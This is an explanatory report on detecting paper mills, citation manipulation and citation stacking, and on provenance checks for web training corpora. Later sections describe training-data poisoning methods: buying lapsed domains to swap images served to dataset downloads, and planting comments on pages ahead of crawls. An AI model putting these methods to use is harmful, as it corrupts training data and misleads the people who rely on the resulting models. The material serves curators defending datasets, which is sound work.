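This gives a *p* of about 5.8%, so roughly two thirds of the flagged papers were genuine. The estimate is fragile because the false-alarm rate was measured on genuine papers from 2000 and 2010. If the rule wrongly flags 14% of genuine papers from 2023 instead of 11.5%, *p* falls to 2.9%.

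The rule also flags papers by some honest researchers. A doctor at a Chinese hospital who uses a private email address already has three points, and the rule will flag their paper unless the hospital publishes a lot. This may be tolerable for estimating a total, but it would be unfair for judging individual papers.

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, tried to detect mill papers from their titles and abstracts. They reasoned that mills write from templates, which should leave patterns in the wording. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 2,202 retracted mill papers about cancer and the same number of presumably genuine ones. In two tests, the classifier caught 87% of the mill papers, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers in one and 1% in the other.

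The researchers then screened 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and the classifier flagged 9.87% of them. The share was 36% for papers with a first author in China and 2% for the United States. In 2022, the classifier flagged more than 10% of papers in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

How reliable a flag is depends on the base rate, the share of screened papers that are fake. The table shows what share of flagged papers would come from mills at three base rates, if the measured error rates hold.

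| Test | 10% fake | 3% fake | 1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabel and colleagues' points rule | 48% | 20% | 8% |
| Cancer classifier, with 4% false alarms | 71% | 40% | 18% |
| Cancer classifier, with 1% false alarms | 91% | 73% | 47% |

The error rates may well be higher in practice. Scancar and colleagues took most of their genuine papers from four prestigious journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese research. The tests therefore included few ordinary, genuine papers from Chinese hospitals, which the classifier seems most likely to confuse with paper mill products.

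The researchers see no sign that the classifier flags Chinese authors too readily, because 90% of the mill papers it missed had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. This evidence is weaker than it looks. Half of the test papers were genuine, and most of those came from other countries, so Chinese first authors must account for about nine in ten of the mill papers. They would make up about 90% of the misses whether or not the classifier treats honest Chinese authors fairly.

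Three journals now use the classifier to screen submissions. Editors make the final decision and do not tell authors about a flag, so that mills can't learn to evade the classifier. The share of flagged papers stopped rising after 2022, and one of the researchers' explanations is that mills adopted new templates after the release of ChatGPT.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Some journals and conferences screen for machine-written text in general, but a single new model can make detectors outdated. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each one to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

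Detectors trained on a company's earlier models usually caught at least 85% of the rewrites by its next model, but they caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model version, caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

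Even a perfect detector of language-model text would be little help in finding mills, because so many honest researchers now use language models. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that the share of assisted astronomy papers passed half during 2025. It also finds that the excess of telltale words in assisted papers fell from 3.5 times the background rate in 2023 to 1.5 times in 2026, and that "delve" declined after people began to recognise it as a sign of chatbot use.

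### How "vegetative electron microscopy" got into language models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless but appears in about two dozen papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a paper that the journal later retracted. Investigators treated the phrase as a sign of paper mills, while Elsevier at first defended its use in one of the publisher's journals.

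*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s read across a column break and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English text of two Iranian papers, probably through mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

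To find out whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known of the models' training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source, though they couldn't inspect OpenAI's corpus to confirm it.

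Nobody planted the phrase, but it shows that a technical error in very few documents can enter a model and persist through later versions. Little other text could outweigh the error, because no one writes articles about a technique that does not exist. Filtering out every document that contains the phrase would also remove articles that explain the mistake, including the researchers' own.

### Citations that nobody earned

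Mills and their customers also want citations, which universities count as well. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed staff at ten top-ranked universities. Most of the 574 who replied considered citation counts when judging candidates, and over 60% of those who did got the counts from Google Scholar. Scopus selects the journals it covers, whereas Google Scholar automatically indexes documents it finds online.

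In April 2012, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas tested how easily Google Scholar could be fooled (*Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, 2012). They posted six documents under an invented author's name on a University of Granada website. Each document cited the same 129 papers by the researchers' own group. Google Scholar indexed the documents within a month and counted all 774 citations.

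Daniel Torres-Salinas's citations rose from 227 to 409, but his h-index rose only from 9 to 11. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. The researchers deleted the documents on May 17. Twelve days later, Google Scholar still listed them and counted their citations.

Ibrahim and colleagues found much the same weakness more than ten years later. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news, attributed them to a fictional scientist at a fictional university, and posted them on three preprint servers. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations, all from the scientist's own papers. It also indexed papers that existed only as entries in the other papers' reference lists. One server deleted the papers after two weeks, but the citations remained.

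The team then bought 50 citations for the same fictional scientist from a company that advertised a citation-boosting service. The citations came from five papers, four of them published in one special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers did not cite any of their listed references in the text.

Buying citations leaves a pattern because sellers save work by putting many of them into each paper. The researchers propose a citation concentration index, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite a scientist at least *n* times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations, 99% scored 12 or less, while five suspicious profiles scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also score above 40, but they receive only a small share of their citations in bulk. The index is therefore more informative when combined with that share, though even then a high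 score is only a reason to investigate further.

Other false citations never appear in a paper. Publishers register each article's details, including its reference list, with Crossref, an organisation whose records feed many citation databases. In July 2024 a reader noticed that an article in the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology* had 237 citations three months after publication. The articles that supposedly cited it did not mention it, because the references existed only in the Crossref records.

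*Detection of metadata manipulations* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) reports at least 80,205 such references in 2,782 of the journal's records, all to the journal itself. One article gained 6,059 of them, though the researchers see no reason to blame its authors.

Comparing the number of references in the record with the number in the PDF overstated the number of false references by 7%, because the software that reads reference lists from PDFs misses some entries. A better method searches the full text for each registered reference and flags those with no close match. Another finds the last genuine reference in the PDF and treats everything registered after it as false. These two methods agreed on 93% of the articles, and their totals differed by less than 1%. But the second needed adjustments specific to this journal, so the text search should work better for other journals.

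Some documents seem to exist only to carry citations. In 2026 Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found a fake article on SSRN, a preprint server owned by Elsevier, while checking who had cited her work. Many of its references were unrelated to its subject, according to Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles*. O'Brien and two colleagues traced a wider network of fake articles across several servers. The publishers' association ALPSP, in *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, suggests that some articles may have entirely invented author lists because they exist to carry citations.

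### arXiv's limit on submissions

Preprint servers check papers only lightly, so a surge in submissions puts pressure on their moderators. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

The limit controls volume without testing quality. It delays a careful researcher who has three finished papers but lets through two worthless ones from someone else. It also does little to stop a paper mill, whose many customers could each submit under their own name.

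Checking identity may be a better defence. Ibrahim and colleagues could open accounts for their fictional scientist on three of four servers, but not on arXiv, which required an email address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from another scientist.

### What carries over to web corpora

Curators of web text can use batch signatures. Shared images, matching dates and repeated templates reveal mills because reusing material makes bulk production cheaper, and the same should be true of websites. A page that looks normal by itself may share its layout, pictures and minute of publication with five hundred others. As with tortured phrases, curators should expect each signature to become less useful once producers learn about it, but should keep using it on older text.

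Curators can also track who approves bad material for publication. A few dozen editors handled nearly a third of the retracted articles at *PLOS ONE*, and four of the five papers that supplied purchased citations came from one special issue. On the web, the nearest equivalents are sites that publish other people's material, such as press release services and blogs that sell guest posts. A curator could count the known bad pages each site has carried and compare that with the number expected by chance. Sites that exceed the expected number should be checked rather than automatically removed, because they may also carry legitimate pages, just as most articles accepted by the flagged editors have not been retracted.

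Corrections are slow in both settings, and they don't always reach the copies. Google Scholar kept counting citations from deleted papers, much as a corpus keeps a page that its publisher has taken down. A curator can at least remove retracted articles from the academic part of a corpus before each new edition. This would take little effort, but based on Richardson and colleagues' projection, it would eventually catch only about a quarter of suspected mill articles.

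Other methods depend on institutions that the web lacks. Most web pages have no named editor whose record a curator could test. Nobody retracts them either, so the web has no equivalent of the Retraction Watch database, which held 64,457 retractions in June 2025 and supplied the cancer classifier with its training examples. Without a large set of confirmed cases, a curator can still build a classifier for manufactured pages but will struggle to measure how often it raises false alarms.

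Web pages also lack fixed records. A journal article has a permanent identifier, a dated history and a text that should not change without notice, so Besançon and colleagues could compare the registered references with the published ones. A website's owner can rewrite a page, change its date or delete it without telling anyone. The closest substitute for a fixed record is often an earlier crawl of the same address.

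## Citation cartels and the tests that find them

Both paper mills and other journals can supply a journal with citations. Researchers have built statistical tests to find journals that get suspiciously many citations from one another. Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, publishes a yearly list of journals whose figures it considers distorted. Outsiders can check the tests against that list.

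### Impact factors and how journals distort them

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the formula. For 2025, it is

impact factor = citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024

A journal with 100 articles and 250 citations has an impact factor of 2.5. Fifty more citations would raise it to 3.0, but a journal with 2,000 articles would need 1,000 more for the same rise. A small journal's impact factor is therefore much easier to inflate, as long as the extra citations go to papers from the last two years.

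The simplest method is self-citation, in which a journal cites its own papers. Some self-citation is normal, since a specialist journal's authors build on each other's work. Clarivate ranks every journal in its subject category with and without self-citations and looks for journals whose rank depends unusually heavily on self-citation.

In citation stacking, a donor journal cites a different journal, the recipient, at an unusually high rate, and most of these citations go to papers from the two years that count toward the recipient's impact factor. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists two such pairs. *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of all its citations to that journal fell within the two-year window. For *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*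 and *Chemical Methodologies*, the figures were 17% and 87%. Clarivate exempts new journals from this test because all their papers are recent.

A citation cartel is a group of journals that coordinate exchanges of citations. The term implies an agreement, which citation counts cannot prove. Clarivate avoids having to prove one by suppressing a journal's impact factor for a year without accusing anyone, and the publisher can appeal if it has supporting data.

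The number of suppressions is a poor guide to how common the practice is. Clarivate suppressed 33 journals for self-citation in 2020, but 10 journals in 2021 and three in 2022, according to Retraction Watch (2024). The total was four in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Retraction Watch (2025) counted four of the 20 as suppressed for stacking. Clarivate attributed the 2024 increase partly to the 7,200 journals it added to the rankings that year.

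### Why dense citation proves little

Searching for groups of journals that cite each other heavily mostly finds research fields rather than cartels. Crystallography papers cite other crystallography papers, so the field's journals form a dense cluster without anyone arranging it. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020) point out in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* that such clusters are the norm. A guest article for COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, acknowledges that small fields look even more suspicious, because their few journals have little choice but to cite each other.

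Individual papers cluster in the same way. *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi, 2026) divides a network of 500,000 papers into communities and ranks them by an index of six measures. Besides density, these include how far a community's internal citations exceed the expected number and how many of them seem superficial. Ranking the communities by density alone gives a noticeably different order, with a correlation of 0.513, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper does not test the index against known cartels, so the comparison does not show which ranking is better.

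Comparing suspected cases with similar people or journals is more informative, but any difference may still have an innocent explanation. *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis, 2026) matched 9,431 authors who publish mostly in low-impact journals with authors of similar productivity in the same broad subject who publish mostly in high-impact ones. The first group cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often, though the rates were low in both groups, at 0.40% and 0.06%. A small specialty whose members work together and publish in a minor journal could produce the same gap. The researchers say the labels they give to unusual authors do not imply misconduct.

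A useful test therefore has to estimate how many citations two journals would exchange anyway, given their fields and sizes. This statistical estimate of normal behaviour, called a null model, is the baseline for judging whether an observed number is excessive.

### How CIDRE works

Kojaku and colleagues built such a test for journals and named it CIDRE, short for "citation donors and recipients". It has six steps:

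1. **Build a network for each year.** An arrow from one journal to another carries the number of citations that the first journal's papers made that year to the second's papers from the previous two years. These are the citations that count towards an impact factor.
2. **Estimate the normal number for each pair.** An algorithm sorts journals into blocks with similar citation patterns, which roughly correspond to research fields. The null model then calculates how many citations to expect between two journals from their sizes and their blocks.
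3. **Keep only excessive links.** A link stays if its number of citations is significantly above the expected number, and if more than half of everything the first journal cites in the second comes from the last two years.
4. **Score each journal.** The donor score is the share of a journal's outgoing citations that are excessive and go to other journals in the group. The recipient score is the equivalent share of its incoming citations. At the start, the group includes every journal in the network.
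5. **Drop journals that score below 0.15 on both.** Removing a journal changes its neighbours' scores, so CIDRE recalculates them and repeats this step until no more journals drop out.
6. **Separate the remaining journals into connected groups.** CIDRE reports each group with more than 50 internal citations.

The expected number in the second step is

λ = *C* × (*d* / *D*) × (*r* / *R*)

Here *C* is the number of citations from the donor's block to the recipient's, *d*/*D* is the donor's share of the citations its block gives, and *r*/*R* is the recipient's share of the citations its block receives. CIDRE treats the actual number as random, with a Poisson distribution whose mean is λ, and calculates the probability of a number at least as high as the one observed. A year's network has so many links that some would look excessive by chance, so CIDRE applies a correction designed to keep false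 positives to about 1% of the links it marks. It also raises any λ below one to one, because otherwise a single citation between two distant fields could count as excessive.

### A small recipient with a large donor

Suppose a small optics journal receives 400 citations in a year that count towards its impact factor, and 240 of them come from one very large optics journal. The large journal gives 20,000 such citations altogether. Optics journals as a whole give 200,000 and receive 180,000, and 135,000 of these go from one optics journal to another. The null model expects

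135,000 × (20,000 / 200,000) × (400 / 180,000) = 30

citations from the large journal to the small one. The actual number is eight times as high, far beyond anything chance would produce, so the link passes the test if it also meets the two-year condition.

The small journal has a recipient score of 240/400, or 0.60, four times the threshold. The large journal has a donor score of 240/20,000, or 0.012. CIDRE drops the large journal unless it also receives many excessive citations. Once the large journal is gone, the small journal's excessive citations come from outside the group, so its score falls to zero and CIDRE drops it too. The output therefore omits a link that the test correctly detected.

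If a small journal had supplied the same 240 citations, the result would be different:

| | Large donor | Small donor |
|---|---|---|
| Citations the donor gives in total | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Citations it gives the recipient | 240 | 240 |
| Expected number | 30 | 1.5 |
| Recipient score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Donor score | 0.012 | 0.24 |
| Result | Both journals dropped | Both journals reported |

The recipient gains the same amount in both cases. CIDRE reports only the second because it requires a journal to have at least one high score, and a large donor's score is low no matter how much it helps the recipient. The same problem would arise with hyperlinks if the donor were a large website.

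### The first test

Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on 48,821 journals from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers and their citations. It detected 184 groups for the years 2010 to 2019, with an average of four journals each. Clarivate and its predecessor had suspended 22 groups of journals for stacking. CIDRE found 12 of these, 10 of them earlier than the official reports did. A suspended group counted as found if at least two of its journals appeared in a CIDRE group and made up at least half of that CIDRE group.

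Three standard methods for detecting communities in networks found none of the 22 suspended groups. The groups all had fewer than five journals, and the researchers thought they might be too small for these methods, so they reran two of the methods with limits on community size and again found none. This is good evidence that the null model helps, because the community methods used the same citations but did not test which were excessive.

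Gaps in the data caused some of CIDRE's misses. For three of the suspended groups, the database contained no citations from donors to recipients in the years before the suspension. In another group, most of the suspicious citations came from two papers that the database left out because their journals later retracted them. When the researchers put the papers back, CIDRE found the group.

### The 2026 audit

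Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, tested CIDRE on later cases, with much worse results. The audit used OpenCitations, a free database with 1.96 billion citations in its January 2024 version, and compared the output with Clarivate's lists. Between 2018 and 2023, Clarivate had named 15 donor-recipient pairs for which both journals could be matched to the database. CIDRE found none of them. The algorithm that sorts journals into blocks gives somewhat different results each time, so Mohasel Arjomandi repeated the test with eight different sortings. CIDRE found none of the pairs in any of these runs.

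One cause was missing reference lists, because OpenCitations depends on publishers depositing their papers' references with Crossref, and some do not. Mohasel Arjomandi measured the effect by trying to reproduce the self-citation shares that Clarivate publishes. For 36 of the 50 journals whose reference lists were in the database, the result was within 10 percentage points of Clarivate's figure. For seven journals whose lists were missing, the open data showed no self-citation, although Clarivate had suppressed all seven for it.

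The data also lack reference lists for several journals that donated citations in stacking schemes. An analyst who finds nothing unusual about a recipient journal may be unable to see where its citations came from, so the audit recommends reporting how complete the data are for the journals involved.

The other cause was the size of the donors. For two pairs from 2023, the data were nearly complete, and the links met CIDRE's criterion for excessive citation. The *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* had a recipient score of 0.83, but its donor, *Optik*, had a donor score of only 0.057. *Climate Change Economics* had a recipient score of 0.32, and its donor, *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*, had a donor score of 0.035. CIDRE dropped the donors and, as a result, the recipients too, as in the optics example.

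Kojaku and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 because every recipient suspended for stacking got at least 15% of its citations from donors. That is a reason to use 0.15 for recipients, but it doesn't show how much of a donor's output goes to recipients.

Lowering the threshold for donors does not solve the problem. Large journals have excessive links to many others, so keeping them joins unrelated groups together. Mohasel Arjomandi kept the recipient threshold at 0.15 and tried four lower thresholds for donors:

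| Donor threshold | Journals in the largest group | Named pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (original) | 28 | 0 of 15 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 0 of 15 |
| 0.05 | 163 | 0 of 15 |
| 0.02 | 656 | 0 of 15 |
| 0.01 | 3,056 | 0 of 15 |

At 0.02, three of the 2023 pairs appear in the output, but all in a single group of 345 journals, so a reader could not tell from the group's member list which journals were stacking citations.

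The result of none of 15 somewhat understates CIDRE's ability to find stacking. In the open data for 2015, one of its groups contained only *Applied Clinical Informatics* and *Methods of Information in Medicine*, which both lost their impact factors for stacking that year. It found another exact match in 2017. Neither match counted towards the 15 because Clarivate had not said which journals were paired. CIDRE can evidently find stacking between small journals. The two studies also used different databases and mostly different years, so the drop from 12 of 22 to none of 15 does not measure a change in how journals behave.

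### Looking only at recipients

Mohasel Arjomandi's fix keeps CIDRE's null model but drops its groups. It flags a journal that receives at least 50 excessive citations if they make up at least 15% of all the citations it receives. The donor's size no longer matters. In the optics example, 240 of the small journal's 400 citations are excessive, so the new rule flags it whatever else the large journal cites.

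Clarivate's lists for 2015 to 2023 include 30 stacking journals that the audit could evaluate. Mohasel Arjomandi excluded two because their cases had inspired the new rule. The rule flagged 10 of the remaining 28 (36%) in at least one year, compared with 3.4% of all journals.

Part of this difference comes from journal size. The rule almost never flags very small journals, because they seldom receive 50 excessive citations, and most of the listed journals are larger. Listed journals were still five times as likely to be flagged as unlisted journals of similar size (36% against 7.1%). That ratio is imprecise because so few journals are listed (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.9).

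Simpler rules give an idea of how much the null model contributes:

| Rule | All journals flagged | Listed journals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15% and 50 excessive citations, allowing for field and size | 3.4% | 10 of 28 |
| The same, allowing for size only | 11.6% | 14 of 28 |
| Largest donor gives at least 43% of citations | 3.4% | 3 of 28 |
| Largest donor gives at least 15%, and at least 50 citations | 3.0% | 7 of 28 |

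Ignoring fields more than triples the number of flags but adds only four listed journals, so allowing for fields makes the test much more selective. The last rule needs no null model and does nearly as well. It found seven listed journals, and the difference between seven and ten could easily be chance. On this evidence, anyone who can't fit a null model could start with this rule and lose little.

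Even the best of these rules produces long lists. The evaluation covered 29,611 journals, so 3.4% is about 1,000 flags over nine years. Only 10 of those flags were for journals Clarivate had listed for stacking. The others are not necessarily false alarms, because Clarivate may have missed cases.

Mohasel Arjomandi sampled 196 of the most consistent flags and looked for independent warning signs. At least one was present for 28.1% of the flagged pairs and 6.1% of comparable unflagged pairs. But the most common sign was that the donor and recipient had the same publisher, which would also be true of many innocent pairs.

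In flagged pairs, the median citing paper cited the recipient about twice, compared with 1.28 times in similar pairs, and its title had less in common with the titles it cited. The excess was spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few with very long reference lists, so a curator who looked only for extreme papers would have missed most of it.

Some flags came years before Clarivate acted. The rule flagged *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, and Clarivate listed it in 2023. In four of those five years, the largest source of excessive citations was *Information Sciences*, the donor that Clarivate later named.

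These are hindsight results, so Mohasel Arjomandi also ran a forward test, fixing the list of flagged journals before looking up which journals Clarivate had suppressed for 2024 and 2025. Six journals in the evaluation were newly listed for stacking. The rule had already flagged one of them, the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, in 2022. It had flagged 2.3% of all other journals. One in six is a higher rate, but it is not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce at least one match about 13% of the time. The citation data also ended in 2023, so the rule could catch only stacking that had begun before then. The test is too small to show whether the rule can predict new cases.

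### Identical reference lists

Some tests don't need an estimate of normal citation. In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) looked for papers with identical reference lists. The study began when one of the researchers found themselves falsely listed as an author of a nonsensical article on Google Scholar. The article led the team to five accounts that had uploaded 2,988 papers to ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers. Many of the recent ones appeared to be written by language models.

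The researchers found 240 groups of papers with the same references. Independent authors rarely choose exactly the same sources, even when they work on the same question. The shared references also showed who benefited. One author had 436 citations on ResearchGate, 224 of them from these groups. That doesn't prove the author bought them, because a seller can add references to uninvolved researchers to make a list look more natural.

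For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on almost 35,000 papers in high-energy physics and found 309 groups, about one for every 110 papers, compared with one for every 12 in the ResearchGate collection. Most of the physics groups were also small, and many were artefacts of the dataset, which records only citations between its own papers. Two different reference lists therefore look identical if the only references the dataset includes are the ones they share.

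The ResearchGate data may have the same weakness, because the site loads its lists gradually and the researchers captured only about a quarter of the references. The lists within some of the 240 groups might therefore differ in the references that weren't captured, though this is less likely for the larger groups. The method is easy to run and explain, but it needs complete lists, and a seller could defeat it by varying a few references in each paper.

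### Harmless anomalies

CIDRE flagged 159 groups that Clarivate and its predecessor had not suspended. In 93 of them, a single paper or a single author supplied more than a fifth of the group's citations. Kojaku and colleagues examined examples by hand and found ordinary explanations for some of them.

**Bibliographies.** The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual list of new work on the Romantic poets. The list for 2015 was 42 pages long, 40 of them references. It contained all 119 of the journal's citations to seven other literary journals, 110 of which fell within the two-year window used to calculate impact factors. Without them, the impact factors of those seven journals would have been at least 57% lower. Literary journals receive few citations, so one useful reference work can account for most of them.

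**Software papers.** A paper in *Acta Crystallographica Section C* describes SHELXL, a program that crystallographers commonly use. Two other crystallography journals told authors who used the program to cite that paper, and in 2017 the two journals supplied 594 citations to it. Without those citations, the impact factor of *Section C* would have been 22% lower. The citations were accurate, since the authors had used the program.

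**Companion journals.** A learned society may publish two journals for the same readers, one for long papers and one for short ones, and their authors will naturally cite both. Mohasel Arjomandi lists companion journals among the benign explanations for a flag, along with regional research communities and editors' preferences. Harmless companion journals can be hard to distinguish from journals engaged in citation stacking. Papers in *Laser Physics* cited *Laser Physics Letters* 987 times in 2010 and 1,984 times in 2011, and Kojaku and colleagues found no single paper or author responsible for the increase.

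**Data downloads.** The most extreme anomaly in the 2026 audit came from data downloads, not journal articles. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) lets researchers download records of where people have observed species. It registers each download as an item with its own reference list, which credits the datasets and publications behind the records. If Mohasel Arjomandi had counted these items, they would have supplied 99.8% of the citations used to calculate the 2020 impact factor of the taxonomy journal *Zootaxa*, which would have been above 600. By comparison, the top-ranked surgery journal had an impact factor of 16.9 in 2022.

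By link counts alone, GBIF's downloads closely resemble manufactured content. Software generates them in huge numbers, few people read them, and they overwhelmingly cite a handful of journals. But they exist to give proper credit and are openly labelled as datasets. Mohasel Arjomandi removed the distortion by counting only citations from items published in journals. This required only a check on the type of each citing document, with no change to the null model.

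### The surgery guidelines

One group that CIDRE flagged has almost the same structure as the SHELXL group. In 2019, two surgery journals cited a single paper in the *International Journal of Surgery* 483 times. The paper was a set of guidelines for writing case reports, known as SCARE, and both journals required authors to cite it. Kojaku and colleagues calculated that the *International Journal of Surgery*'s impact factor would have been 20% lower without these citations. They also noted that the paper's author was an editor of both that journal and one of the two citing journals, and that a new version of the guidelines entered the two-year impact factor window just as the old one left it. Clarivate reported no stacking in that year's data.

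The practice continued. Retraction Watch's *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026) identified the editor as Riaz Agha, who had founded the journals and sold them to the publisher Wolters Kluwer in 2022. That year, SCARE and two similar guidelines received 1,185 citations, which contributed 3.4 points to the journal's impact factor of 15.3. Agha's instructions to authors also promoted a research registry he owned, which charged £99 per entry.

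Reporting guidelines are legitimate in themselves. Mario Malički, a research integrity specialist at Stanford, told Retraction Watch that he supported asking authors to cite them, and that rankings could easily exclude such citations. Lokman Meho, the bibliometrician who analysed the figures, objected to requiring the citation regardless of its relevance.

The citation network alone would not have been enough to tell SHELXL and SCARE apart, because in both cases the rules of journals in one specialty direct hundreds of citations to a single paper. The reasons for suspicion came from editorial boards, company ownership, and letters telling authors what to cite.

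A week after the investigation appeared, Clarivate stopped indexing new articles from six of the journals while it reviewed them. According to Retraction Watch, Clarivate gave the quality of their content as the reason and would not say whether citations played a part. About 85% of the journals that Clarivate puts on hold eventually lose their place in the index.

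## Provenance: who published a text, where and when

The surgery guidelines looked suspicious because of who was behind them, and web curators need similar information about the texts they collect. Provenance is evidence of who published a text, on what site, when and under what control. It doesn't depend on wording, so curators can use it to distinguish pages with identical text.

A site, a page and a passage can each have a different origin. For example, a gardening site may have had the same owner since 2009, but one of its articles may be a guest post, and a stranger may have written the comment below it. A curator therefore has to look for evidence of origin at all three levels.

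| Level | Signal | Where to find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Age of the domain, changes of owner | Registration records | A lapsed registration can look like a sale |
| Site | Date of first capture | Index of a crawl archive | Crawlers may find a site long after it opens |
| Site | Disclosed addresses of poisoning tools and tarpits | Forums, developers' announcements | Covers only what someone has disclosed |
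| Page | Named author | Byline, the author's other work | Names are easy to invent |
| Page | Content credentials | Signature attached to the file | Rare on ordinary web articles |
| Passage | Written by the site or by a visitor | HTML of the page | Plain text loses the boundary |
| Passage | Date it appeared | Earlier captures of the page | Many pages have no earlier capture |

A byline is useful only if a curator can check it, for example against a university page that lists the article among the author's work. A name alone is weak evidence of authorship. One researcher found that Google Scholar listed them as an author of a nonsensical article.

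Content credentials are a stronger form of identification. The publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The best-known standard, C2PA, grew out of work on images and video. Few web articles carry a signature, so a missing one means little. A valid signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the content is reliable, since a propaganda outlet can sign its articles as easily as a newspaper can.

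People who build poisoning tools and tarpits often announce where they are running them. Zhang and colleagues recommend using these disclosures because they work no matter how convincing the generated text is. Turning them into a blocklist takes some effort. The researchers sifted 173 candidate addresses to find the eight they studied, and one of those turned out to serve ordinary blog posts, so blocking it would have removed the wrong pages. Such a list also misses site owners who pass a tool's output through their own domains without disclosing it.

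FineWeb records each page's address, but developers normally lose the connection between text and address when they convert documents into tokens and pack them into large files for training. *OriginBlame* (2026) describes a tool that indexes the source of each stretch of tokens. A developer could use such an index to find a fake site's text in the packed files before the next training run.

### Domains that changed hands

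Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain's registration lapses and someone else buys it, the new owner decides what later users receive. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in each. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total, because its developers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

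The researchers bought several of these domains, answered every image request with a "not found" error, and counted the requests. Over six months, they logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already done this, by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since a dataset's release. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain, which a speculator had bought and was using to serve an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison of the images turned up two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had re-encoded their pictures. The researchers found no cases in LAION-400M, a much larger dataset. A new registration date is therefore a reason to check a site again, but only weak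 evidence that someone has changed its content maliciously.

Carlini and colleagues asked the datasets' maintainers to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets now do so, and the most popular download program has an option to check the hashes. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without them. One reason may be the amount of data a strict check would discard. Of CC3M's original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 copies exactly, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images, most of them probably harmless.

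Text corpora such as FineWeb avoid this problem because they distribute the text itself. A change of domain owner still matters for the next crawl, since the new owner keeps the domain's age and inbound links. A curator who uses domain age as a sign of trust should count it from the last change of owner.

### Comparing snapshots of a page

Changes within a page can be as important as changes of owner. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find text that visitors have added, though they did not test the idea. A curator could do it in five steps:

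1. Look up every capture of the address in the archive's index, which stores a checksum for each, and skip captures that are identical.
2. Extract the text of the remaining captures with the same software, so that any difference comes from the page and not from the extractor.
3. Cut each version into runs of five words, as MinHash does, and mark the passages in the newer version whose runs do not occur in the older one.
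4. Record the date of the last capture without the passage and the first capture with it.
5. Search for the same passage among the additions to other sites.

Suppose the archive holds copies of the clover page from June and October, and the forty words in praise of a weedkiller appear only in the October copy. Someone added them between those dates, which is normal for a page that accepts comments. If the same forty words appeared on 300 unrelated sites during the same months, they probably came from a single source.

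Curators have to compare versions of a page before removing duplicates. If someone plants a forty-word comment at the end of a 600-word page, 596 of the new version's 636 five-word runs also appear in the old one. That is a similarity of 0.94, so MinHash will almost certainly treat the two versions as copies. Dolma 3 keeps the latest copy, so it would discard the older version, which a curator needs in order to notice the planted comment.

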